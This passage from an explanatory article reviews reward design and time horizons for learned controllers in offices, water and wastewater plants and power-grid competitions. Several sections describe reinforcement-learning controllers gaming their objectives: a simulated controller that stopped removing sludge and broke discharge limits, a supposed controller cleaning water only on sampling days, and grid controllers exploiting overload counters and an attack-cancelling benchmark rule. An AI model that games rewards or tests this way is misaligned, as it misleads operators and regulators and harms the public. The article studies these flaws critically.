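The new controller reportedly used 11.2% less energy and produced 44.2% less discomfort and 47.3% less fan fluctuation than the best competitor on each measure. Those figures come from the tests with the penalty, which made most of the other methods use more energy and leave more people uncomfortable. Without the penalty, the new controller still did better on all three measures, but by smaller margins of 7.6%, 28% and 18%.

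The last row of the table shows the effect of replacing the held-action target with an ordinary one-step target. Energy use increased by only 3.6 kilowatt-hours, less than the variation between training runs of that version, and most of the advantage over DreamerV3 remained. The predicted baseline and the way the network used it probably contributed more, although the study has no test that removes the baseline alone.

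The comparison with model predictive control may also be unfair. That controller used the same world model, which was trained only on futures with constant fan settings. If the planner evaluated plans that changed the settings over time, it relied on predictions the model was not trained to make.

Yang and colleagues also tested longer forecasts, with decisions every 15 minutes. Extending the forecast from 15 minutes to an hour reduced energy use from 143.2 to 137.4 kilowatt-hours, but extending it to two hours brought no further saving. An hour may be long enough for the fans and room air in this office, but a building with heavy concrete floors could take much longer to respond.

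They ran a second test on a simulated data centre with Chicago weather, where their controller saved the most energy in every month and had the smallest temperature violations. They have not tested it in a real building. In each test, they trained the world model on the same simulator they used to test the controller, so its forecasts may be less accurate in a building with worn fans, open windows and people who don't follow the recorded pattern.

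## Water plants: chemical dosing and aeration

Some decisions in a water plant take months to show their full effect, whereas a bad setpoint in an office usually shows up within a day or two. Over time, too much of a treatment chemical can make a filter less efficient, and too little air can reduce the number of bacteria that clean sewage. A controller rewarded every few minutes for saving chemicals or electricity could look successful for weeks before either problem appeared.

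### A drinking-water plant with 480 sensors

A pilot plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, Canada, treats river water in two stages. It first mixes in a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together, and then pulls the water through a membrane that filters out the clumps. Several times a day, the plant backwashes the membrane by pushing clean water through it in reverse.

Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *GVFs in the Real World*, tested whether a learning system could predict the plant's sensor readings, as a first step towards controlling it. The plant records 480 readings every second. Dirt and moisture build up and make the readings noisy until an operator cleans the sensors. The range of normal readings also changes when the plant switches between production and backwashing, so a pressure that is routine in one mode could signal a fault in the other. The team therefore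 gave the learner the plant's current mode as an input.

Operators typically change the chemical dose no more than once a day, but they can adjust the mixing speed at any time. A new dose changes the pressure on the membrane within 30 minutes, while overdosing gradually reduces the filter's efficiency over months. An operator who raises the dose when the river turns muddy therefore learns whether the pressure has improved long before learning whether the filter has lost efficiency.

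Much of what affects the plant happens outside it. In winter, clean water flows under the river ice, and in spring, melting snow brings mud and organic matter from the whole watershed. A fire in the town can suddenly raise demand. Janjua and colleagues gave the learner a running average of each sensor's past readings, which makes up for some missing information but can't be used to predict next week's rain.

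### Predicting a discounted future

The learner's predictions took the form of general value functions (GVFs). A GVF predicts a discounted sum of one sensor's future readings:

G = o₁ + γo₂ + γ²o₃ + γ³o₄ + …

G is the return from reinforcement learning, with sensor readings (o₁, o₂ and so on) in place of rewards. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, the weights on the readings add up to 100, so a pressure that stays at 10 units gives a G of 1,000. If the pressure is about to climb, G rises before the pressure does.

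The learner can correct a GVF every second by comparing each prediction with the next reading plus the discounted next prediction. Suppose it predicts 980, then reads a pressure of 10.2 and predicts 1,000. The first prediction should have been about 10.2 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,000.2, so the learner raises it slightly. If a system instead predicts the single reading 100 seconds ahead, that prediction can't be checked until the 100 seconds have passed.

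In the main test, the team trained on four days of records and then replayed the fifth day as if it were live. The GVF predictions had a lower relative error than 100-second-ahead predictions on all five sensors compared. GVFs predict a discounted sum, which is smoother than a single reading and therefore easier to predict, so the lower error doesn't show that they are more informative. The learner also predicted the pressure jump during an early-morning maintenance clean, but got its shape wrong.

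A longer test used records from November 2022 for training and tuning, and the first week of December for testing. Two copies of the learner, one frozen and one still learning, started the week with large errors. The copy that was still learning soon corrected its errors for water temperature and membrane pressure, but the frozen copy did not. River water changes enough in a few weeks that a model trained once can go out of date.

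The learner only made predictions and never changed a dose or started a backwash. The team named both kinds of control as next steps.

Using these predictions for control would require longer horizons. A discount factor of 0.99 covers about 100 seconds at one reading per second, and about 17 minutes in the December test, which used one reading every ten seconds. Neither covers the 30 minutes that a new dose may take to affect the membrane. At one reading per second, a 30-minute horizon needs a discount factor of about 0.9994, and a 30-day horizon needs 0.9999996. With one step per day, 0.967 is enough for 30 days. A controller for both dosing and filter wear would probably need separate predictions with different step lengths.

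A discounted sum is also a poor way to predict whether a reading will cross a limit. If the pressure jumps from 10 to 20 for the next five seconds, G rises by 49. A lasting increase from 10 to 10.49 raises G by the same amount, but only the jump might damage the membrane. Enforcing a pressure limit therefore requires predicting the highest reading, with predictions like those BCOOLER used.

### Choosing a learner's settings from old records

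Before a learner is deployed, someone has to choose settings such as its learning rate, which determines how far each new reading shifts its predictions. In a slow plant, a bad choice could take weeks to notice. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on the Drayton Valley records and used them to generate artificial sensor data, so that they could compare learning rates before deployment.

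Two neural networks tended to break down after 50 to 100 steps, but a simpler method produced realistic membrane pressures for 30,000 steps. It finds the recorded moments most similar to the current one and continues with what happened next. It also generally ranked the learning rates in the right order. Because the method never leaves the recorded data, it stays realistic but couldn't show what would happen at a dose nobody had tried. The learner in this study, published in August 2026, was still passive.

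### RLCore's controller

The evidence on live control at Drayton Valley comes mainly from RLCore, a company founded in 2024. Its co-founder and chief technology officer, Martha White, also co-wrote both prediction studies. In June 2026, RLCore launched RLTune, software that works through a plant's existing control system to adjust chemical doses, pumps and the blowers that supply air to sewage tanks.

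According to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, RLTune first learns from a year or two of plant records and keeps learning while it runs. White told the magazine that people don't have time to change a dosing rate every five minutes, which the software can do. But if a dose takes 30 minutes to affect the membrane, the software has made six more decisions by then, which makes it harder to tell which decision caused the effect (credit assignment).

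RLCore's *Safety Guardrails* lists limits on each setpoint, on how far the setpoint can move in one step, and on process readings, along with alarms and an off switch. Operators can take over at any time. Ganesh Rao, the company's chief executive, gave the example of an operator knowing that a football game will raise the load on the plant, which is information the software lacks.

White said that the software learns only indirectly, through the historical records, from what operators do when they take over. An operator may therefore have to step in again at the next game. If games matter often enough, giving the controller a calendar of local events would be better than relying on someone to remember.

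### What the company has measured

RLCore's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* reports that the controller cut chemical costs by 13% compared with dosing by operators, and that the average response time fell from 12 hours to one hour, a 92% reduction that the company calls a 95% improvement. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* repeats the 13% figure and adds that backwashing wasted 15% less water.

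RLCore hasn't published the data behind the 13%, or how it allowed for differences in the river. Clearer water needs less coagulant, so a mild spring could produce part of the saving. Underdosing also leaves more fine particles for the membrane to catch, and any lasting damage to the membrane would appear after the chemical bill had fallen.

RLCore's *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent* provides some evidence on membrane condition. It reports permeability, the amount of water that passes through each square metre of membrane per hour at a given pressure. The controller adjusted the flow and duration of backwashing on one set of membranes. Over ten months, that set's permeability went from 11 units below that of a comparison set to 32 units above it, which RLCore describes as a 25% increase.

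Running two sets of membranes side by side is a good design for a slow process, since both receive the same river water and neither carries over effects from the other's controller. But according to the chart's caption, another AI agent ran the comparison set until September. For much of the trial, the result therefore compares one AI controller with another, not with ordinary operation.

The town wants to replace its membranes less often, and permeability is also a proxy for that. The membranes cost about $3 million and last roughly ten years. RLCore estimates that one extra year of membrane life would save $300,000, but says only that higher permeability may provide it. Stronger backwashing could in principle keep the pores clear while wearing the material out faster, and ten months is too short to rule that out.

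The early experiments did not put the town's water at risk because the pilot sent all its treated water to the sewer while the software learned by trial and error, according to *ISL Adapt* from Amii, the Alberta institute where the research began.

RLCore's other main site is the Gold Bar wastewater plant in Edmonton, run by the utility EPCOR. The software there controls a scrubber, which uses chemicals to remove foul-smelling hydrogen sulphide from the air. RLCore's *How Smart Process Automation Cut Wastewater Chemical Costs By $75,000 Annually* reports that chemical spending fell by about 25% and that removal efficiency was safely above 90%. Elsewhere on its website, RLCore reports a 47% reduction in scrubber chemicals at EPCOR and does not reconcile the two figures. A directory, the Water Equipment Registry, lists a median efficiency of 90.2%, up from about 81%. If that median is right,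 the scrubber was at or below 90.2% half the time, which is hard to describe as safely above 90%.

The company's figures for aeration are even weaker. Rao told WaterWorld that a simulation predicted savings of 15% to 20% for a new customer with a power bill of about $250,000 a month, and that measured data would follow in two months.

### A reward that can trade away a household's water

RLCore's *Deployment & Integration* says that operators provide the reward specification and guardrails, but the company publishes no example. Hajgató, Paál and Gyires-Tóth (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems*, show how much can depend on one. Their simulated controller sets pump speeds for a water network using this score:

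score = 8/16 × share of locations with acceptable pressure + 5/16 × pump efficiency + 3/16 × share of flow not involving tanks

The weights are arbitrary, as Hajgató and colleagues acknowledge. In a network with 100 locations, losing acceptable pressure at one lowers the score by 0.005, and raising pump efficiency by 1.6 percentage points offsets that loss. A location slightly below the pressure limit also lowers the score as much as one with no water at all. A utility would probably make minimum pressure a constraint.

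The last term penalises filling or emptying tanks. That suits the simulated problem, which leaves out changes in demand over time, but it would discourage a real controller from filling tanks overnight when electricity is cheap.

### Aeration and the bacteria it sustains

Most large wastewater plants use activated sludge, a mixture of bacteria and other microbes that feed on the pollution in sewage. Many of these microbes need oxygen, so blowers push air into the tanks. *From Data to Decision* (Wang, Lu and colleagues) attributes 50% to 70% of a treatment plant's energy use to aeration, which makes it an obvious target for an energy-saving controller.

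Removing nitrogen takes two steps. Bacteria called nitrifiers use oxygen to turn ammonia into nitrate. Other bacteria then turn the nitrate into harmless nitrogen gas, but they work well only where there is little oxygen. Plants therefore combine aerated and unaerated tanks and pump water between them. More air helps remove the ammonia, but too much can interfere with removing the nitrate.

Oxygen levels respond to the blowers within minutes, while the nitrifier population changes over days to weeks. Suppose the plant removes 10% of its sludge each day to stop it building up. If the nitrifiers grow by 12% a day, their numbers rise by about 2% a day. If cold water or a lack of oxygen slows their growth to 8%, their numbers fall by about 2% a day and halve in five weeks.

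Sparks (2025), in *The X of Industrial Control, Data-Driven Modelling, and Digital Twins at WRRFs*, used the link between population and oxygen to control a full-scale plant in Virginia. Without its correction terms, his formula for the oxygen setpoint has the form:

oxygen setpoint = K / (R − 1)

K is the oxygen level at which nitrifiers work at half their full speed. R is the amount of ammonia they could remove with unlimited oxygen, divided by the amount they need to remove. The table uses invented values, with K at 0.5 mg/L, R starting at 1.5 and the population shrinking by 2% a day.

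| Day | Nitrifiers remaining | R | Oxygen needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.50 | 1.0 mg/L |
| 9 | 83% | 1.25 | 2.0 mg/L |
| 15 | 74% | 1.11 | 4.6 mg/L |
| 21 | 65% | 0.98 | No amount is enough |

For the first week or so, the blowers can compensate for the decline in nitrifying bacteria at modest cost. By the third week, the plant can't meet its ammonia target however much air it uses, and rebuilding the bacterial population takes time. A reward based on the next few hours of energy use and ammonia levels would barely reflect the decline until more air could no longer fix it.

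Sparks separated the fast decisions from the slow ones. The controller sets the oxygen level, while a plant simulation recommends how much sludge operators should remove to keep enough nitrifiers. Because water takes time to travel from the inlet to the last aerated zone, the controller also has to act before its ammonia sensor detects a problem. It predicts the ammonia level from the incoming load and corrects the prediction using recent errors.

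After tuning, the average ammonia error in the tank with this controller was 0.20 mg/L, compared with 0.81 mg/L in a neighbouring tank with the standard controller. The tanks differ physically, so the controller may not explain the whole gap. The controller uses an explicit model instead of reinforcement learning, but the result is full-scale evidence that a controller can manage the delay between adding air and measuring the result.

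### Two rewards in a simulated plant

Researchers often test wastewater controllers on Benchmark Simulation Model No. 1 (BSM1), a standard simulated plant with five treatment zones and a tank where the sludge settles. *Optimizing Control of Wastewater Treatment Plant With Reinforcement Learning* uses BSM1 to compare two rewards. The first encourages the controller to keep enough oxygen in the aerated tanks (aerobic conditions) and minimise total nitrogen. The second adds a term for aeration energy.

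The table uses invented numbers to show how the energy term can change the controller's choice. All four settings provide enough oxygen, so the first reward is minus the total nitrogen. The second reward also subtracts 0.05 for each kilowatt-hour. The best value in each column is in bold.

| Oxygen | Total nitrogen | Energy per hour | Reward without energy | Reward with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
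| 1.0 mg/L | 15.5 mg/L | 100 kWh | −15.5 | −20.5 |
| 1.5 mg/L | 14.2 mg/L | 120 kWh | −14.2 | **−20.2** |
| 2.0 mg/L | 13.6 mg/L | 145 kWh | −13.6 | −20.9 |
| 3.0 mg/L | 13.4 mg/L | 200 kWh | **−13.4** | −23.4 |

If the permit allows 14 mg/L of nitrogen, the legal setting that uses the least energy is 2.0 mg/L of dissolved oxygen. Without the energy term, the controller uses 55 kilowatt-hours more than this to remove another 0.2 mg/L of nitrogen, which the permit does not require. With the energy term, it stops at 1.5 mg/L of dissolved oxygen and exceeds the nitrogen limit. A designer can obtain the 2.0 mg/L setting by minimising energy subject to that limit.

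The Gdańsk study tested its controller in four weather scenarios and found better aeration efficiency and a lower overall cost, but concluded that the approach still needed improvement. The controller could change only the air supply to three tanks.

Croll, Ikuma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Potential for Reinforcement Learning-Based WRRF Control Optimization*, used the BSM1 benchmark's cost formula as the reward. The formula adds the costs of energy and sludge disposal to a charge for the pollution that the plant releases. A controller that set only the oxygen level cut the total by 1.8%. A controller that chose seven settings cut it by 8.1%, and the treated water still met the benchmark's limits.

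The team then had the controller also set how much sludge to remove. Sludge disposal was the largest cost, so the controller almost stopped removing sludge and incurred the pollution charge instead, which was the cheapest option under its objective. Total cost fell by 11.5%, but the treated water no longer met the limits.

Croll and colleagues suggest that the formula may undervalue pollution. Raising the pollution charge could help, but it would still be a fixed penalty, with the same weakness as in data-centre cooling, so a permit limit works better as a constraint. The horizon also matters, because unremoved sludge builds up over days and a short simulation can miss some of its cost.

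One of the learning algorithms that Croll and colleagues tried met the limits by switching between very low and very high oxygen setpoints. This worked in the simulator, but it would wear out real equipment. The reward did not penalize wear, so training did not discourage the switching.

Predictive controllers are just as sensitive to their targets. *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025) simulated a controller whose nitrogen target changed each month. For one of the three targets, the controller moved air from the fourth tank to the second. For the other two, it reduced aeration in all five tanks.

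### From simulations to a laboratory reactor

In his TU Delft master's thesis, *Artificial Intelligence for Optimising Water Management and Control in Critical Infrastructures*, Sacile (2025) asked how European plants could use reinforcement learning safely. He trained two aeration controllers with operating data from the water company SUEZ and tested them under varying energy prices and sewage loads. The controllers used less energy than the existing control and kept oxygen levels stable.

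Sacile concludes that the results confirm the method is feasible for real plants, but the tests used a linear model, in which doubling an increase in airflow doubles its effect. In a real tank, each extra unit of air adds less oxygen as the water approaches saturation, and the bacteria gain little from more oxygen once they have enough. Because of these differences, the thesis supports a trial more than deployment.

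Sacile also interviewed 15 regulators, utility managers and researchers in Italy, France and the Netherlands. The main barriers they identified were fragmented governance, limited infrastructure and a lack of knowledge about AI. He recommends pilot projects, training and regulatory sandboxes, in which a plant can test new technology under a regulator's supervision.

In *Agent-Reactor Integration for Intelligent Wastewater Treatment*, Ziang Zhu and colleagues at Nanjing University connected a learned controller to real laboratory bioreactors. The controller set the oxygen level and the rate at which water recirculated between zones. According to a blog's summary of the paper, *The AI That Learned to Clean Sewage (And Actually Explain Itself)* (2026), it reduced nitrogen exceedance by about 30% during short disturbances, compared with a controller based on expert knowledge, and operating costs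 fell by 36.5%.

A 30% reduction leaves about 70% of the exceedance, so the result is an improvement but doesn't demonstrate compliance. Short disturbances test how the controller handles a sudden load, but not whether its actions sustain the bacteria for months. The cost saving may not carry over to a full-scale plant, where pumps and blowers have different efficiencies and account for different shares of the bill.

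Zhu's team also approximated the controller with decision trees, which represent its behaviour as a series of yes-or-no questions, and measured which inputs affected it most. The controller's choices broadly matched what engineers know about the process. This kind of analysis makes strange behaviour easier to find, but a controller whose choices are chemically sound can still be optimising an incomplete objective.

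In this field, the phrase "full-scale" can mislead readers about how a controller was trained. Yunus, Jalla and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility*, trained a controller for the tanks in which microbes turn sludge into biogas. The facility is full-scale, but the controller learned from 2.7 years of simulated operation in a digital twin.

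### Permits based on averages and samples

A controller can receive a nitrogen reading every few minutes, but a regulator may judge the plant on its monthly or annual average, on individual samples, or on both. Penalising every reading above the limit is simple, but it can make the controller use energy to reduce brief peaks that the permit allows. Rewarding only the final average delays the feedback by weeks.

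Suppose a permit limits average nitrogen to 10 mg/L over 30 days, with equal flow each day. If the plant averages 8 mg/L for the first 20 days, it can average 14 mg/L for the last ten and still comply:

(20 × 8 + 10 × 14) / 30 = 10

A controller that minimises energy under a monthly average limit can save energy by using the whole allowance. It could clean the water well while electricity is cheap, then cut aeration near the end of the month. This may be reasonable for total nitrogen, which contributes to algae growth over a season, but not for ammonia, which can kill fish within hours. An average limit therefore works best alongside a cap on individual readings.

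The controller also needs inputs that track the averaging period, such as the remaining allowance and the number of days left. On day 21, identical sensor readings call for different actions depending on whether the average so far is 8 or 11 mg/L. Aiming below the legal limit helps too, because a storm on day 29 leaves little time to recover. The controller also has to plan beyond the end of the month, or it could start the next one with too few nitrifiers.

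When flow varies, a simple average of daily concentrations can differ from a volume-weighted average. For example, if 20,000 cubic metres flow at 8 mg/L one day and 40,000 at 14 mg/L the next, the simple average is 11 mg/L and the volume-weighted average is 12 mg/L. The controller's constraint has to use the same calculation as the permit.

Another problem is that sampling can hide short peaks. Many plants collect small amounts of water over 24 hours and mix them into one sample. If nitrogen is at 20 mg/L for two hours and 7 mg/L for the rest of the day, the mixed sample measures about 8.1 mg/L, and the record doesn't show the peak that reached the river.

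Occasional samples can also miss the days when a plant exceeds its limit. If a plant exceeds its limit on 5% of days at random, it has a 54% chance of passing all 12 monthly samples and a 7% chance of passing all 52 weekly ones. A clean record from monthly samples is therefore weak evidence that a new controller complies. If a controller is rewarded on sample results and can infer the schedule, it could learn to clean the water properly only on sampling days. Using continuous sensor readings for training and official samples as a separate check removes that incentive.

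The official record may also arrive slowly. EPCOR's *2024 Annual Wastewater Treatment Plant Report* (2025), for example, assesses a year of monitoring at Gold Bar for Alberta's environment regulator. If an error in the controller's objective causes a slow decline in water quality, it should trigger an alarm at the plant long before it appears in such a report.

### Nitrous oxide

A plant can meet its nitrogen permit, use less electricity and still do more harm to the climate. The microbes that remove nitrogen also produce nitrous oxide, a gas that warms the climate about 273 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide over a century. Neither of the Gdańsk rewards includes nitrous oxide. BSM1's standard biological model doesn't calculate it either, so adding it to the reward would require extending the simulator.

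A small increase in these emissions can cancel the climate benefit of a large energy saving. Suppose a plant receives 400 kg of nitrogen a day and 1% of it leaves as nitrous oxide. That is 4 kg of nitrogen, or 6.3 kg of nitrous oxide, which has the same warming effect as about 1,700 kg of carbon dioxide. If aeration uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours a day and the grid emits 0.3 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, a 10% energy saving avoids 90 kg of carbon dioxide a day. That benefit would disappear if the share of nitrogen leaving as nitrous oxide rose from 1% to just over 1.05%.

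Whether less aeration increases nitrous oxide emissions depends on the plant. Nitrifiers can produce more nitrous oxide when they have too little oxygen. But too much air can carry oxygen into the tanks where other bacteria convert nitrate to nitrogen gas, and interrupt the conversion at nitrous oxide. Bubbles also carry dissolved nitrous oxide out of the water. Cutting aeration could therefore raise emissions in a tank that is short of oxygen and lower them in one that has too much. Rapid switching between high and low oxygen, as in one of Croll and colleagues' simulations, may also cause emissions that an energy meter can't measure.

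The microbes add a delay. *Archetypal Microbiome Profiles as Indicators of Nitrous Oxide Emission States* (2026) examines whether the mix of microbes in activated sludge can indicate how much nitrous oxide a plant is emitting. It draws on earlier work that links seasonal emissions in one treatment plant to nitrification failures and changes in the microbes. If a controller's changes to aeration gradually shift the microbial population, emissions could rise weeks later, when operators are unlikely to connect the rise to the aeration.

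No public measurements show how the learned aeration controllers covered here affect nitrous oxide emissions. A live trial could measure the gas above the tanks of two parallel treatment lines that receive the same sewage but use different controllers. Because emissions vary with the season, the trial would need to run for about a year.

Once a plant can measure the gas, its designer can put electricity and nitrous oxide in the same unit:

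climate cost = electricity × grid emissions per kilowatt-hour + 273 × nitrous oxide emitted

Where continuous gas measurement is too expensive, a limit on nitrite could serve as a proxy. Nitrite is an intermediate product of nitrogen removal, and high levels often accompany high emissions. This relationship varies between plants and seasons, so operators would still need occasional gas measurements to check that the controller was lowering emissions and not just the nitrite reading.

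## Power grids: keeping lines within their limits

A power grid responds much faster than the bacteria in a sewage tank. When a switch opens, power reroutes almost at once, so a controller can soon detect whether it has relieved an overloaded line. But other effects of the same decision build up over minutes, hours or days, and a reward based on the line flows at that moment leaves them out.

Current heats a transmission line. If the wire gets too hot, it can sag dangerously close to the ground or damage equipment, so each line has a thermal limit. A line's load is its flow divided by that limit, so a load of 105% means the flow exceeds the limit by 5%.

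In 2019, RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, launched Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions in which software controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps. The first grid had 20 lines and one of the 2020 grids had 59, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). The 2026 grid has 186 lines.

### Fast flows and slow consequences

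Physics determines how power spreads through the network, so operators can't send it down a chosen line. When one line disconnects, its flow moves to the others. The table shows how quickly different effects appear under typical competition settings.

| Effect | Time scale |
|---|---|
| Power flows | Change within one step |
| Line heating | A line disconnects after more than three overloaded steps in a row, or at once if its load exceeds 200% |
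| Waiting times | Three steps before the controller can operate the same line or substation again, and ten before it can reconnect a line that tripped from overload |
| Cascading failure | Each line that trips can overload others, which then trip in turn |
| Battery charge | Rises or falls over hours |
| Planned outages | Known in advance, and can last for hours |

The simulator approximates heating by counting consecutive overloaded steps, and it resets the count as soon as the load returns to 100% or less. A line that repeatedly runs at 110% for three steps and then 99% for one never trips. Heating rises with the square of the current, so that line would receive about 15% more heat on average than it would at its limit. A controller could learn to exploit this by repeatedly overloading lines without tripping them.

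Battery charge can also run down while every line stays within its limits. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) simulates a 2,000-megawatt-hour store that starts with 500 megawatt-hours, and ends the run if the charge reaches a set boundary. A steady shortfall of 50 megawatts would use up the initial charge in ten hours, which is beyond the horizon of a controller that plans one hour ahead.

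### Switching inside a substation

At a substation, each line, generator and customer connects to one of two or more metal bars called busbars. If everything shares one bar, the substation is a single junction. Moving some connections to a second, separate bar splits it into two junctions, which changes the routes power takes.

Suppose lines A and B each bring 80 megawatts into a substation, while C carries away 105 and D carries away 55. If each line's limit is 100 megawatts, C is overloaded. Connecting A only to C, and B only to D, would put 80 megawatts on each outgoing line. In practice the incoming flows would shift too, so controllers usually simulate a switching action before taking it.

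Switching costs almost nothing, whereas redispatch (changing the output of power stations) is expensive. However, a split substation has fewer spare routes. If line A failed in the example, C would lose its supply.

The number of options grows quickly. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), reports about 65,000 for the 36-substation grid used in 2020. Most entrants therefore limit their controllers to a much shorter list, often of a few hundred actions.

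### How the competitions keep score

The 2019 challenge scored controllers by adding up the spare capacity on every line at every step. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) explains that a run ending in a blackout scored zero, even if the blackout came on the last day.

A later version measures cost, including the cost of any blackout. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) describes the scale, on which matching the cost of doing nothing scores 0 and an 80% saving scores 100. If doing nothing would cost 10 million, mostly because of a blackout, a controller that cuts this to 6 million scores 50.

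The 2026 edition weights operating cost at 80% and the use of available renewable energy at 20%. A controller that gains four points on the renewable measure can therefore lose almost one point on cost and still improve its total score.

### What entrants trained on

A score that arrives at the end of a simulated week or month gives a learner little guidance about individual decisions, so entrants wrote their own rewards for each step. The table lists five of those that van der Sar and colleagues collected.

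| Reward | What it pays at each step | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Line margin | 1 − load² for each line, or 0 if the line is overloaded | How severe an overload is |
| Most loaded line | 2 − load if the highest load is below 95%, otherwise 2 − 2 × load | The state of every other line |
| Survival | 1 if the grid is still running | Costs and near misses |
| Energy loss | The share of generated power that reaches customers, minus 0.9 | Line limits, except indirectly |
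| Composite | A weighted sum of costs, overloads, distance from the normal connections and spare capacity | How operators would make the same trade-offs |

The line-margin reward can increase even when a switching action overloads a line. Suppose the action raises one line's load from 98% to 104% and lowers another's from 60% to 50%. The first line's reward falls from 0.04 to 0, and the second's rises from 0.64 to 0.75. The total rises, although the first line will disconnect if nothing else changes. A controller with a long enough horizon could learn to avoid this, because the disconnection would reduce its later rewards. A team that came third in a 2020 competition also added a direct penalty of 50 times the overload, which would be 2 points in this example.

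An early version of the competition software had a similar fault. Its reward counted overloaded lines, so two situations with the same number of overloads scored the same, however severe the overloads were. *Design and implementation of an environment* (2021) describes the flaw and replaces the count with a measure of how heavily each line is used.

The winner of the 2023 competition used the reward for the most loaded line and added 4 points for every step in which its controller did nothing. If the highest load is 97%, doing nothing earns 4.06 points, while switching to bring the load down to 80% earns 1.20. Switching earns more overall only if it prevents larger losses later, such as the 10-point penalty for a blackout and the rewards missed afterwards. The bonus discourages needless switching, but the grid's costs don't determine that it should be 4 points.

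### Do better rewards make better controllers?

Van der Sar and colleagues trained the same learning algorithm with each of six rewards on a simulated grid of 14 substations. The average reward per run varied widely, but the controllers all lasted for a similar share of each run, 84% to 89% on average. The reward totals aren't directly comparable, since two of the six formulas include a 500-point bonus for finishing. Even so, a high total was a poor indicator of how well a controller ran the grid.

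The rewards mattered more in a second set of tests, for which the team trained controllers on a grid where lines were attacked at random. In tests without attacks, average survival ranged from 45% to 74%, depending on the reward. In tests with attacks, every controller failed within about the first 6% of the run on average. The choice of reward can't make up for a lack of the actions or training a controller needs to cope.

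Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, found a much larger effect. Their controller searches through possible sequences of switching actions with a method based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. They trained it with different rewards on a 14-substation grid and recorded the best average survival each version reached, out of 8,064 steps (28 days).

| Reward | Steps survived |
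|---|---|
| Survival | 7,937 |
| Original AlphaZero reward, based on line loads and disconnected lines | 7,485 |
| Energy loss | 6,705 |
| Composite | 4,484 |

Zetto and colleagues suggest that the more detailed rewards created conflicting goals. A search that loses points for a brief rise in load may reject a sequence of actions that would have kept the grid running. Their search also picks its final action by how many steps the grid survives under each sequence, so the survival reward fits their method particularly well. This may explain why the survival reward had a smaller advantage when van der Sar and colleagues tested it with a different algorithm. For controllers trained without attacks, it performed nearly the same as line margin. For those trained with attacks and tested without them, average survival was 69% with the survival reward and 58% with line margin.

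The survival reward does not account for cost, but this did little harm here because the controller could only switch connections, which limited how much it could spend. If it could also redispatch power stations or turn off wind farms, it could keep the grid running at enormous expense and still receive the full reward.

Adding goals can also help. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025) trained controllers with separate rewards for low line loads, few split substations and infrequent switching. When lines failed, these controllers were 30% more successful at preventing a blackout than one trained on line loads alone. But the grid had only five substations, and the team used two test scenarios. The team also chose the longest-surviving controller from a set trained with different reward weights, so some of the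 advantage may come from having more controllers to choose from.

*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents* evaluates its controllers with the competition formula as well as the training reward, because a controller can maximise its reward while doing badly on things the reward leaves out. This check takes little extra work, and it works best when someone other than the reward's author writes the second measure.

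### Why many controllers wait until a line is nearly full

Since 2019, most entrants have used an activation threshold. The controller does nothing while every line's load is below, say, 95% of its limit. Once any line reaches the threshold, the learned policy chooses an action. The policy therefore doesn't have to learn that a healthy grid is usually best left alone.

Van der Sar and colleagues tested four thresholds, keeping each the same in training and testing. Average survival was 45% with a threshold of 80%, 68% with 90%, 87% with 95% and 97% with 99%. Controllers with higher thresholds also took fewer actions that left the grid unchanged.

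The threshold is part of the objective, although it isn't in the reward, because it prevents the controller from switching while the lines are below it, even if switching would help later. This did no harm on the 14-substation grid, which had no planned outages or batteries to prepare for. But on a grid where a line will be taken out of service for maintenance in an hour, the best time to act may be while every line is still at 80% of its limit.

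The threshold can also change the horizon. Suppose training discounts rewards once per decision, with a discount factor of 0.99. A controller that decides every five minutes effectively counts about 8 hours of rewards. If the threshold is crossed four times a day and the controller makes one decision each time, it counts about 25 days. Anyone comparing two thresholds may therefore also be comparing different horizons.

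### A ten-minute plan with additions

Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, show how a controller can plan over a short horizon and handle slower effects separately. They entered the 2026 challenge run under AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for critical networks. Their controller simulates each promising action ten minutes ahead, without a learned policy, and picks the one with the lowest cost, which combines line loads, wasted renewable energy and redispatch. The penalty for an overload grows up to fourfold as the line gets closer to tripping, so the cost partly reflects how long the line has been too hot.

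Ten minutes is too short to prepare for a planned outage. The controller therefore looks for outages due within the next hour, simulates the nearest one as if it happened immediately, and rearranges the grid if the result looks dangerous. When overloads persist, another check looks 40 minutes ahead. The team removed one component at a time and repeated 764 simulated runs:

| Version | Runs completed |
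|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Without preparation for planned outages | 689 |
| Without the 40-minute check | 688 |
| Doing nothing | 152 |

Another addition exploits a rule of the benchmark. A simulated opponent attacks lines in three regions, but it cancels an attack if any line on that region's target list is already disconnected. The controller therefore keeps one listed line disconnected in each region. This reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed runs from 679 to 706.

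On a real grid, an open line wouldn't stop a storm from hitting another one, and it would remove a spare route for the power. Krame Kadurha and colleagues state this limitation clearly. In this case people found the loophole and wrote it into the controller, but a learning controller could find it by trial and error and wouldn't be rewarded for reporting it. Controllers optimise against the opponent's rules, so benchmark designers need to check those rules as carefully as the score.

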